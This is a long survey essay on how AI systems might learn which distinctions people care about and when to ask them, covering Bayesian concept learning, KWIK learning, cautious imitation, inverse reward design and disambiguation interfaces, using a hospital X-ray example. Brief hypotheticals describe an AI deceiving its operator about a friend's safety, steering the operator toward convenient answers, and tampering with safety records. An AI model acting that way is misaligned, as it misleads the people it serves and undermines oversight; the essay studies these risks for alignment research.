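A system can handle the second kind of case by recalculating after every answer, as these methods do. The first kind is harder because the system may stop before it reaches the combination that matters. In principle it could plan whole sequences of questions, but Tuisov notes that the exact calculation is generally intractable. Edge cutting avoids the problem but doesn't account for the stakes. A system could also score questions in pairs. This is manageable for REVOIR's five candidates, which make only 10 pairs, but a hundred candidates would make 4,950.

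## How could a system know what people care about?

To calculate the value of a question, a system needs losses like the hospital's 100 for a missed collapsed lung and 5 for a false alarm. Those numbers depend on what people care about, which the questions were partly meant to reveal. The whole task therefore looks circular:

1. To ask only about the differences that matter, a system has to know which differences matter to people.
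2. What matters to people is part of what the questions were meant to teach it.
3. So before it has asked, it can't tell the important questions from the trivial ones.

The first premise is too strong, because a system only has to do much better than chance. Suppose it has 1,000 possible questions, of which 10 matter. A rough filter keeps 8 of the 10, along with 5% of the other 990, or about 50. A person who answers these 58 questions settles 8 important ones, while 58 picked at random would include fewer than one important question on average. The two important questions that the filter discards are hard to find, though. If the system also asks 20 of the 942 discarded questions at random, it has only a 4% chance of including either one.

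The second premise treats knowing which features matter as the same thing as knowing what people want done about them. A new clerk at the hospital may not know whether the software should flag collapsed lungs or drains, but can tell that this matters more than the typeface on the scans. The usual reply to the circularity objection is that rough knowledge like the clerk's is enough to choose which questions to ask, and people's answers supply the detail.

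This reply works as long as people care about the usual things. A system with ordinary assumptions would treat the brightness of a scan as trivial, but a hospital comparing two scanners may care mainly about brightness. The reply therefore depends heavily on where the system gets its coarse knowledge of what people care about.

### Three horses

One of Soares's leads was to study how people learn concepts from a handful of examples. *How to Grow a Mind* (Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues, 2011) reviews research on this. A child who has seen three different horses usually applies the word "horse" to all horses and nothing else. But the three animals also fit "all horses except Clydesdales" (a heavy breed) and "all animals". Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) mention a stranger possibility for the word "dog", "all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse".

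Tenenbaum and colleagues explain the child's choice with Bayes's rule, which multiplies two numbers for each reading. The prior is how plausible the reading was before the examples, and the likelihood is how probable the examples would be if the reading were right. If the examples are random draws from everything the word covers, a reading that covers *s* things gives *n* examples a likelihood of

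1/*s*ⁿ.

According to the size principle, among the generalizations that fit the examples, those that cover fewer things have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows with each example.

Suppose a farm has 100 animals, including 20 horses, 4 of which are Clydesdales. The child sees three horses, none of them a Clydesdale. The priors below are made up.

| Reading | Animals covered | Prior | Likelihood | Probability after three examples |
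|---|---|---|---|---|
| All horses | 20 | 50% | 1 in 8,000 | 95.5% |
| All horses except Clydesdales | 16 | 1% | 1 in 4,096 | 3.7% |
| All animals | 100 | 49% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.7% |

"All animals" does badly because three horses in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant any animal. "All horses except Clydesdales" has the highest likelihood of the three hypotheses and loses only because its prior is low. Its prior is low because common words tend to name coherent, distinctive categories.

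A system therefore can't learn from the size principle that brains matter more than wind. "Happy people in calm weather" covers fewer things than "happy people", so it has the higher likelihood if all the examples come from calm days. Only a prior that treats weather as irrelevant counts against the narrower reading, and more examples from calm days will gradually outweigh that prior. In the farm example, "all horses except Clydesdales" becomes the more probable reading after 18 examples without a Clydesdale.

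The effect is much stronger in the hospital, where every labelled collapsed lung has a drain. If half of all collapsed lungs have one, each example doubles the odds of "collapsed lung and drain" relative to "collapsed lung", so twenty examples multiply them by about a million. The reasoning fails because the labelled images include no untreated patients and so aren't a random sample of collapsed lungs. A system has to know how people collected its examples before it can apply the size principle safely.

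### Coarse knowledge before detail

According to Tenenbaum and colleagues, useful priors come from knowing how the world is organized. With 16 animals, a new word could refer to any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 groups. If words name only the branches of a family tree that splits in two at every fork, 15 groups remain. This restriction helps only if the right group is among the 15 or close to one of them.

People also have to learn the tree, so the circle seems to reappear one level up. But a learner can often pick up a general pattern from less data than the details require, because many details all count as evidence for the same pattern. Tenenbaum and colleagues call this "the blessing of abstraction". In a simulation they describe, with six diseases and ten symptoms, a program is given only 16 unlabelled yes-or-no facts about each patient. After 20 patients, it had inferred that the facts fall into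 two groups and that causes run only from one group to the other, but not which diseases cause which symptoms. After 80, it had nearly all of those links right. A program that looked only for individual links was still inferring false ones after 80 patients.

This is the most direct answer to the circularity argument, because it shows that coarse knowledge can come before detailed knowledge. By analogy, a system that has seen many people make many choices might learn that they care about health and seldom about wind, long before it knows what any one person wants. But the simulated program was learning about the world, and a system also needs data about people to learn which parts of the world they value.

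The system also needs some constraints to start with. In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) accept that some of a learner's constraints must be innate, though it can acquire the rest. A machine's designers have to supply the innate ones.

### A model of the operator

Soares points out that an intelligent system with a refined model of human beings may already have the data it needs to work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. Its designers could designate one part of its world model as the operator, write rules for extracting that person's preferences, and have the system rate outcomes by those preferences. The system could then settle the obvious questions itself and ask the real operator about the rest.

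Those rules are hard to write. Soares imagines an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. If the system reports in both cases that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it, the operator may well seem happier in the second case. So a system that learned preferences only from what the operator sees could learn the wrong ones.

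The system can also influence the person it is modelling. If it does well whenever the operator is satisfied, it has an incentive to make the operator easier to satisfy. Its designers can't simply forbid it to affect the operator, because, as Soares notes, every question it asks has some effect. The system could steer the operator towards convenient answers through its choice of questions.

### Concepts that come apart

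Stuart Armstrong, one of the developers of ACE, uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept to situations where the features behind it no longer occur together. The 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* gives an example with pictures of either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the left-hand curve of the upper zero would classify the pictures just as well, and so would hundreds of other fragments. Which features are useful to separate depends on the unlabelled pictures the system receives next. If those pictures show a zero above a one, the useful features are the two whole digits, and if they have half-digits swapped, the useful features are the halves.

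So a system can learn from the cases it meets which features no longer occur together, but not which of those features people care about. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pressed Armstrong on this with the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that gets longer almost every day. Each new length is a situation that no earlier example covers. The evidence so far fits both "I want a high bank balance" and "I want a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that". Turning off everyone's consciousness would also be a new situation, but that change would matter enormously. Armstrong agreed that the difference is obvious, "but we're using our human judgment for that".

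Armstrong suggested several substitutes for this judgement. A system could favour simple readings, or notice that people's other values don't suddenly reverse. It could also consider that people would say, if asked, that they don't want their values to depend on a blockchain. Designers could add a rule that values don't reverse without a reason, but the rule doesn't help much by itself, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a reason. Asking people looks more promising, since one answer about blockchains would rule out a reversal at any length of the chain.

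Armstrong, however, considers asking people a stopgap and thinks it is harder to get the intended concept onto the list of candidates. Armstrong also believes that a system with a good model of the world will find that concept fairly easily. Suppose its training data are videos of happy people. "Produce videos like these" fits best, but "make actual people happy" fits nearly as well, and far better than anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong called this a strong belief that had not been proved.

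The belief is close to the more general claim that human concepts are natural ones that any good learner will tend to find. Tenenbaum and colleagues similarly recommend descriptions that follow "the grain of the world". One reason for doubt is that which concepts seem natural depends partly on what the learner is trying to do. One of Armstrong's own posts from 2026, *Value generalisation theory of change*, gives an example. A geologist out walking distinguishes many kinds of rock, while a doctor on the same path may notice only whether a rock is pretty or in the way. The doctor, in turn, distinguishes many medical conditions that the geologist does not.

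According to the same post, deciding which details are key is a judgement call that gets harder as situations become less familiar. One example is whether an AI's report to a person should mention the suffering of insects. In the follow-up, Armstrong (2026) proposes a research programme to build systems that can make such judgements, starting with recognizing when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that bears on people's values. The programme has no results yet.

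### Birds, tumours and satellite photographs

Some evidence suggests that models pick up human-like concepts from pretraining on large collections of images or text. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) gave models a few labelled examples, then added labels for the cases on which each model's most probable answer had the lowest probability.

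On the Waterbirds pictures, a pretrained network selected birds on the wrong background for labeling far more often than chance would predict. Its final accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen examples, and it matched the random method's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels. The gains were smaller on other tasks, at 2 points for spotting people in photographs where people usually came with buildings and 1 point for predicting the star ratings of product reviews. Networks without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own examples, and sometimes did worse.

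Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because pretrained networks represent features like the bird and the background separately. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to predict the combination of bird and background from a network's internal representations. It was right 40% of the time with a pretrained network and 31% without pretraining, compared with 25% for guessing. This supports their explanation, though the paper's phrase "far more linearly separable" somewhat overstates the difference.

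The method did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse, on images of tumour tissue and on satellite photographs, which look very different from the pictures the network had seen in pretraining. It may also do poorly on the hospital's X-rays, which are unlike everyday photographs too. Like DivDis, the method is limited to the kinds of image in the unlabelled collection.

These 2022 results show that a pretrained model can detect differences that people would recognize. They don't establish whether it can identify the important ones, because Waterbirds was built around a single difference that its makers cared about.

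### Scoring what is missing

Language models have more direct evidence, because they learn from what people write, including what people ask for and complain about. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, had a language model rate the details in a set of instructions. It gave each detail 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality, meaning how badly the task would go if an agent got it wrong, and the same for guessability, meaning how easily an agent could work it out. The two scores give

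priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

This is a rough version of the value of information, with the stakes multiplied by the chance of a wrong guess. For an agent preparing a payroll spreadsheet, it might work out like this:

| Missing detail | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name the finished file must have | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Which attendance file to use, if the agent can look in the folder | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
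| A rule that the instructions repeat elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A purely cosmetic choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pu and colleagues then deleted details from the instructions for 13 office tasks and ran agents on the resulting 233 incomplete versions. The agents failed every time on 146, had mixed results on 54, and reliably succeeded on only 15. The other 18 had turned into different but valid tasks. So the model seldom picked a detail that made no difference.

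That result gives the coarse-knowledge reply only limited support, because the test was easier than the real problem. The scoring model had help, such as the checks that would later grade the agents' work. Some of the failures may also have had other causes than the missing details, since on 4 of the 13 tasks, no model had fully succeeded even with complete instructions.

A detail can also be critical to passing a check even if few people care about it. One task asks for sky-blue column headings and gives the exact colour code. An agent that chose a slightly different blue could fail the check, though few office managers would mind. Pu and colleagues compared the scores with agents' results, not with people's ratings of importance. Models did poorly on Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, where many of the unimportant facts sounded important.

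### Knowing what matters and asking about it

A model that can rate importance well may not use that ability when it chooses its own questions. Pu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to score the details. When the same model worked as an agent on 100 programming tasks with details missing, it asked no questions, even though it had a tool for asking.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the scorer sees the complete instructions, while the agent has to notice that something is missing. But real requests don't come with a complete version either. Vague wording seems to make missing details harder to notice. When Pu and colleagues replaced details in the office tasks with phrases like "the file" instead of deleting them, the number of versions on which the agent always failed rose from 146 to 173. They suggest that vague phrases often lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions.

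GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem, asking questions in 97% of its runs on a set of tool-use tasks. Across all the tasks, a language model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

A short note about the user changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions. It asked 266 in 300 runs when the note described a user sitting with it and waiting to help, but only 124 when the note described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It also asked most often when the missing detail was critical and least often when it was harmless, so it evidently had some sense of what mattered. But it missed useful answers when working for the executive. Being able to ask raised its score for partial progress by 17 percentage points with the executive and 26 with the helpful user.

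Greater intelligence won't necessarily close this gap. Soares compares it to people using contraceptives even though they understand that sex evolved for reproduction. Armstrong likewise distinguishes an AI that knows which course people would consider best from one that follows it.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by rating disagreements in a separate step. The hospital could have a language model rate each disagreement between its readings, and use the ratings as rough losses when it calculates which questions are worth asking. An untreated patient going home should get a high rating, and a blurred scan a low one. A radiologist would still have to check the low ratings, because otherwise no one would see and correct a disagreement that the model wrongly rated as trivial.

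## What if an unlikely reading would do great harm?

Suppose the hospital's system now assigns a probability of only 0.001 to reading L ("collapsed lung") and the rest to the reading that the hospital wanted a drain detector. An X-ray shows a collapsed lung and no drain. Flagging it has an expected loss of 0.999 × 5, or about 5, and not flagging it has an expected loss of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the system doesn't flag it. A radiologist's answer would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.1, but asking adds a loss of 1. A system that compares expected losses therefore doesn't ask either, although it may be sending home a patient who needs treatment.

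If the numbers are right and this is the only such image, that decision is reasonable. A system that asked in 1,000 unrelated cases like this one would lose 1,000 by asking and prevent, on average, one loss of 100. But one answer about untreated lungs settles every later image of the same kind, so asking is worthwhile once the hospital expects more than ten of them. The losses would also come together, because the system fails every one of these patients if L is right.

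The probability could easily be wrong, too. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.001, asking would break even on a single image. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 comparable judgements without a mistake, and a hospital is unlikely to have that many about what it meant by its own labels. Several methods therefore rely less on small probabilities, or not at all.

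### Answering only when every reading agrees

The strictest of these methods is KWIK learning, from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). A KWIK learner is given one case at a time and must either answer correctly or output "I don't know", in which case it is given the right answer. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a set limit, and the number of times it outputs "I don't know" must also be limited.

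The simplest version works with a finite list of readings:

1. For each new case, work out the answer under every reading still on the list.
2. If all the answers agree, give that answer.
3. If they differ, ask, and cross out every reading that was wrong.

Four readings fit the hospital's labelled images: L ("collapsed lung present"), D ("drain present"), "both" and "either" (at least one of the two). Suppose L is the intended reading.

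| Next image | Readings left | Their answers | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | L, D, both, either | all yes | answers yes |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | L, D, both, either | L and "either" yes, D and "both" no | asks, and learns that it is yes |
| Drain, no collapsed lung | L, either | L no, "either" yes | asks, and learns that it is no |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | L | yes | answers yes |

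Each question eliminates at least one reading, so a list of *N* readings requires at most *N* − 1 questions. Here the limit is three, and the system needed two. The system doesn't use the probabilities, so it asks about the untreated patient regardless of whether L has a probability of 0.5 or 0.001.

The limit can be much lower than the number of possible cases. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there without a certain peacemaker. With 20 regulars, about a million different groups could turn up on a given night. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 379 answers to predict every fight.

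A learner can also be sure of an answer before it knows which reading is right. In another example, the cost of a stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, and the weights are unknown. If a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, then a stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2 under any weights that fit. The cost of (0, 0, 1) is still unknown. A learner that guessed equal weights would keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover that another costs 12.

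KWIK learning does not assume that new cases resemble old ones. Taylor and colleagues value this because using a system can change the cases it receives. For instance, an army might start disguising its tanks once it learns about the classifier. They hoped for a guarantee that a system would make no significant mistakes, and they cite KWIK as a precedent.

### The price of never being wrong

This guarantee holds only if the right reading is on the list and every label is correct. If labels can be wrong, a single contrary label doesn't rule out a reading. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) handles this by collecting a batch of labels and dropping the readings that make clearly more errors than the best one. This accepts some risk of mistakes in return for fewer abstentions. Noise also requires many more questions. The method of Li and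 colleagues needs 738 tosses to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

Even with perfect labels, some simple kinds of rule take an enormous number of questions to learn. Suppose the answer is yes only when certain conditions all hold, and those conditions come from a list of 40. A learner that may guess "no" when unsure will make at most 41 mistakes before it learns the rule. A KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows like 2^(*n*/2) for *n* possible conditions, which is about a million when *n* is 40, ignoring constants.

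The outlook is better if cases arrive at random instead of in the least helpful order. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) studies a learner that abstains exactly when the remaining readings disagree. After *n* random labelled examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, it abstains on at most

(6.33/*n*) × (*s* + ln(2/δ))

of new cases. Here *s* is the "star number", the largest number of cases for which some reading has rivals that each differ from it on exactly one of them. If *s* is 10, then 1,000 examples bring the share down to 8.7% with 95% confidence. The limit is the same however costly a mistake would be, because this learner makes none as long as the right reading is among its candidates.

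None of this separates trivial disagreements from serious ones. If the hospital's readings also differ on blurred scans, the system asks about blurred scans as readily as it asks about an untreated lung.

The model would ask fewer of these questions if it compared the actions acceptable under each reading instead of the readings' labels. The learner in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) takes a vote among the remaining readings. If some answer is acceptable under all of them, the learner picks such an answer and cannot be wrong. But when no action is acceptable under every reading, the model would still ask, whether the possible loss was 0.2 or 100.

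### Copying a person, and asking when unsure

A system can also learn by imitating a person, which avoids having to define what counts as a loss. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of models of the person it copies. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator hands the decision back to the person.

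Suppose one model of a radiologist flags an image 90% of the time and another flags it 60% of the time. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it flags the image 60% of the time, leaves it unflagged 10% of the time, and asks the radiologist the remaining 30% of the time. If one model always flags the image and the other never does, the imitator always asks.

The set contains only models whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of all models at least as likely. If D has a probability of 0.999 and L has 0.001, the imitator considers L only if α is 0.001 or less. Whoever sets α therefore decides how unlikely a reading can be before the system ignores it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set throughout with probability at least

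1 − α/*w*,

where *w* is the probability that the imitator gave it at the start. If *w* is 0.001, keeping the true model with 99% probability requires an α of 0.00001.

They also prove that the questions become rarer over time, by bounding the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. With two actions and the values above, that bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹, too large to be useful in practice. Their toy example is more encouraging. The imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million models and asked the human agent 487 times on average over 32,768 time steps. No client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked the human about roughly 4% of the requests.

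This imitator asks about any difference in behaviour. If the models differ on whether a radiologist writes "collapsed lung" or "pneumothorax", it hands over the decision just as it would if they differed on treatment. Cohen and colleagues justify this by arguing that if a person never does something, there might be an arbitrarily good reason, and an imitator that never does it either doesn't need to know the reason.

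Some practical methods ask less often by requiring more readings to dissent. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), a robot compares two stretches of movement under *N* reward functions and calculates

4 × (number that prefer the first) × (number that prefer the second) / *N*².

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote, and the robot asks only when the score is above a threshold. If one vote in 1,000 differs, the score is 0.004. Such a threshold reduces the number of questions by ignoring rare readings, including those that would matter most if they were right.

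### Planning for the worst case

A system can use its doubts to choose a safer action instead of asking. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly. She writes a reward function that prefers dirt paths to grass and never thinks of lava. Since the robot trained where there was no lava, any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot should therefore treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants, not as a complete statement of it. The method assumes that

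*P*(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × *U*),

where *U* is how well a robot following the written reward would do in training, judged by the true reward, and β is how good Alice is at writing rewards. Working backwards gives a probability for each possible true reward.

The robot then draws a sample of these rewards and picks the route whose worst score is highest. Suppose a short route scores 8 plus the value of lava, a long route scores 5, and the sampled values for lava are −100, 0 and 100. The short route scores 8 on average, so a robot that averaged would take it. But the short route's worst score is −92, so the cautious robot takes the long route.

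In another test, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on another, though the two sensors had always agreed in training. The robot went to a place that both identified as the target. The hospital equivalent would be to trust only the images on which L and D agree. Even without a lava sensor, cautious robots avoided lava more often than robots that followed the written reward literally, but they did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could misclassify lava as the target.

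Worst-case planning is sensitive to differences that wouldn't otherwise matter. Suppose routes A and B score 10 and 8 under reading X, and 0 and 3 under reading Y. The worst scores are 0 for A and 3 for B, so a robot planning for the worst case takes B. If we add 20 to both scores under Y, B still scores 3 points higher than A under Y, but the worst scores become 10 for A and 8 for B, and the robot takes A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to measure all the rewards from a common reference point. In their tests, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best as that point.

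They also point out that such a robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as dangers like lava. They suggest fixing this with follow-up questions. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) added such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, asking the designer to compare reward functions, and did substantially better in new environments. However, they chose the most informative questions, which aren't necessarily the ones with the highest stakes.

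Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a reading that is "cautious but plausible". If one of the readings is right, a system that blocks an action whenever any reading predicts too much danger can't underestimate the danger, but a single alarmist reading can make it block everything. One version of their method therefore multiplies each reading's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and uses the prediction of the reading with the highest product.

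Oddly, this can raise the estimate of harm when a reading predicts less of it. Suppose L predicts certain harm if the system doesn't flag the untreated lung, and D predicts a 2% chance. The products are 0.001 for L and about 0.02 for D, so the system adopts D's estimate of 2%. If D predicted no harm at all, L's product would be higher and the estimate would jump to 100%. The guarantee for this version holds only after enough random data. A stronger version uses the same kind of cutoff α as the imitator and takes the highest prediction of harm among the readings that pass it.

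Unlike KWIK, both versions ignore disagreements that involve no harm, such as those over blurred scans. But the stronger version was hard to tune in a simulated game where an agent chose among ten levers and some choices could cause an explosion. With a small α, it blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but also earned little. With a medium α, it did about as well as averaging the readings' predictions of harm.

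Caution has a clearer advantage when later data would support the wrong reading. Bengio and colleagues consider two readings of the same safety records, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded", which agree as long as the recording works. If an AI system tampers with the records, the new data will favour the second reading, which is wrong. A system that still gives weight to both readings beforehand can treat the tampering itself as harmful and avoid it.

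### Asking permission

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), describes a system that prevents harm by default and asks questions to become more useful. The example is an office robot that has to turn off a switch. The robot knows that it may change some things, such as its own position, and must not change others. It treats everything else as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

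The robot's quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes involve opening a door, and two of them also involve moving a box that might contain something fragile. The robot finds the best plan if everything doubtful is allowed, then the best plan if the carpet is off limits, and so on. It notes what each plan would change. Another box and another door don't appear in these plans, so the robot never asks about them. This filter removes many trivial questions without estimating what people care about.

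The robot may still have too many questions, so Zhang and colleagues let it ask once, about at most *k* things. It picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a better one. Suppose *k* is 1, and a plan that changes nothing the robot is unsure about is worth 0, one that crosses the carpet is worth 6, and one that opens the door is worth 5. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst outcome is that the carpet is forbidden but the door was allowed, and it loses 5. If it asks about the door, the worst outcome is that the door is forbidden but the carpet was allowed, and it loses 6. It therefore asks about the carpet. The calculation uses no probabilities, so the robot would ask this even if users almost always forbade walking on carpets.

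A default like this can protect against harms that the robot can't imagine. The robot may not know that the user has a cat, but if it has to ask before leaving a door open, the user can think of the cat. This only works if the door is on the robot's list of things that can change. The robot also needs a safe plan to fall back on, which the office robot lacks at first because all its direct routes change something it isn't sure it may change. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers look for the fewest questions that will either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. A hospital has no option that is both harmless under every reading and practical, because flagging every image would swamp its doctors.

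| Rule | What it needs | Questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | accurate probabilities and losses | only those worth their cost | underestimates of a harmful reading |
| KWIK | the right reading on a finite list, correct labels | at most *N* − 1 for *N* readings | as many trivial questions as serious ones |
| Cautious imitation | the person's policy among the models, a suitable α | rarer over time | questions about any difference in behaviour |
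| Inverse reward design | a good approximation of the true reward among the candidates | none in the original version | missed opportunities |
| Cautious harm estimates | a definition of harm, a suitable cutoff | none | almost every action blocked if the cutoff is too low |
| Minimax regret | a full list of possible side effects, ideally a safe default | one, about up to *k* side effects | little gets done if the user forbids most changes |

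The hospital could combine these rules. For example, its system could ask whenever the planned action would lose 50 or more under a reading with a probability above 0.0001, and use expected values for everything else. It would then ask about the untreated lung but not the blurred scan. The hospital would still need rough estimates of the losses. It would also need the probability floor, because a long enough list of readings will include some under which any action is a disaster, such as one on which people's values reverse tomorrow.

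### When the right reading is missing

All these rules can fail without warning if the right reading isn't among the candidates. Suppose the hospital's system has only two readings, D and "both", while the hospital means L. The two readings disagree on an image with a drain and no collapsed lung, so the system asks, learns that the answer is no and crosses out D, leaving only "both". From then on, the system answers no for every untreated patient and never asks again.

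A KWIK learner can discover that its list of readings is incomplete if a label rules out every reading on it, but it gets labels only when its readings disagree. Here the remaining reading is wrong about exactly those patients for whom the system never requests a label. Taylor and colleagues mention a 2011 "agnostic" version of KWIK that tolerates some missing readings, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple weighted sums.

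Another approach is to ask whenever a case looks unfamiliar, even if the readings agree. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can consult a mentor and tries to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. They first prove that this is impossible in general if the agent asks about a shrinking share of cases. When the possible cases divide into many groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help in the others, the agent has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess may carry only a small risk, but together they make catastrophe almost certain, even if the mentor could always have avoided it.

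If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn, and an action that is right in one case is nearly right in similar ones, the agent can bring both its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of cases it asks about toward zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same idea to agents whose actions can have permanent effects.

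The similarity condition is hard to meet in the hospital. The faint edge of a collapsed lung changes only a few pixels, so an untreated patient's X-ray can look very similar to a healthy person's. A system that compared pixels would classify it as familiar and not ask. It would need a similarity measure that gives weight to the lung's edge, and with that measure it would already have most of what it needs to find L.

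Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also requests labels for some cases at random, even when the system is confident, which can expose a missing reading. In theory this takes a lot of labels. Over a million cases, the algorithm randomly checks 10% if one number describes each case and 72% if ten numbers do. The share would be higher still for X-rays, which have many thousands of pixels.

A hospital could choose a lower rate and accept a weaker guarantee. If a radiologist checks one in ten of the images the system is sure about, an average of nine patients will go home untreated before the radiologist catches one. At one in a hundred, the average is 99.

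## How should a disagreement be put to people?

A system can ask many questions, get a true answer to each, and still follow the wrong generalization. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI gives an example in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment. In this version of the tank story, the tanks are in sunshine and the classifier has learned to detect bright pictures. To find out how bright a picture must be to count as a tank, it shows the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user doesn't know what the questions are for and truthfully labels each pattern "no tank". The classifier learns that only very bright pictures contain tanks.

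Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 100, with every tank photograph above 70 and every empty one below 30. The classifier requests labels for patterns at 50, 60 and 65, and people label each one "no tank". Each label halves the range where the cut-off could lie, so five labels narrow it from 40 points to 1.25. But the classifier never requests a label for a tank in shade or a very bright pattern without a tank, because it already predicts both labels with high confidence. Either label would have shown that brightness was the wrong rule.

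These questions are about where a boundary lies. Yudkowsky wants the system to notice that the user could have meant more than one idea, and to ask which. A person in its place might do this in words, or draw new pictures that tell the ideas apart. The hospital's system could ask about L ("collapsed lung") and D ("drain present") in at least five ways:

| Form | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|
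| A telling example | a real X-ray of a collapsed lung without a drain, and the question "Should the software flag this?" |
| A generated example | an X-ray from which the system has digitally removed the drain, with the same question |
| A contrast in words | "Should the software find collapsed lungs or chest drains?" |
| A picture of what each reading uses | one X-ray shown twice, with the lung's edge highlighted in one copy and the tube in the other |
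| A stated assumption | "The software will flag collapsed lungs with or without a drain, unless you change this." |

### Examples, real and generated

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Gustavo Soares and colleagues, 2015) compared examples with descriptions before language models could write code. The software learns to extract data from a document after the user highlights a few samples, and up to 10³⁰ programs can fit the same highlights. One version ran several of these programs on the rest of the document, found the first place where two of them differed, and asked the user which result was right. In a bibliography, for instance, it asked whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. Another version described the programs in English and let the user replace any part.

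In a study of 29 people, the questions reduced errors without slowing anyone down. The descriptions seemed to help too, but the evidence is weaker (*p* = 0.06). People rated the questions 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness and the descriptions 4.2. All but two used the questions when they were available, while only 13 opened the descriptions. Mayer and colleagues think this is because people had to spot a mistake before the descriptions were useful, whereas the questions showed them where to look. Neither made people trust the program more on other files, which seems right, since the questions covered only differences in the file at hand.

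*Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) proves that examples can't rule out certain unwanted operations in a program, which a programmer could easily point to and reject. In its user study, people preferred to comment on parts of the program 66% of the time, and they did this about twice as fast as they gave examples.

When the user's data contain no telling example, a system can generate one. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, had a language model write five programs for a request, along with some tests. The system asks the user about a test that some of the programs pass and others fail, then discards the programs that conflict with the answer. Fifteen programmers used three versions of the assistant and had to say which program, if any, was correct:

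| Version | Right judgements | Mental effort (0–100) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| User confirms or rejects a test result | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| User supplies the result | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

Both kinds of question significantly reduced effort, but only confirming or rejecting tests significantly improved judgements. The differences in time could be chance.

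One test used a function that should find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. The list was 1, 2, 4, 6, so the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer accepted it. When people had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3.

With simulated users who never make mistakes, asking for a test's result always worked better than asking the user to confirm or reject a test. With one question, an older OpenAI model's success rate on the MBPP exercises rose from 49% to 68% if the user confirmed or rejected a test, and to 77% if the user supplied the result. A supplied result gives more information, but people get it wrong more often. A system that chooses its questions by testing them on a perfect simulated user could therefore choose the form that works worse with real people.

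For images, a generated example would ideally change one thing and leave the rest alone, for instance by removing the drain from a real X-ray. Yudkowsky's random pixel patterns are also generated examples, but they fail because they vary the brightness without ever including a tank.
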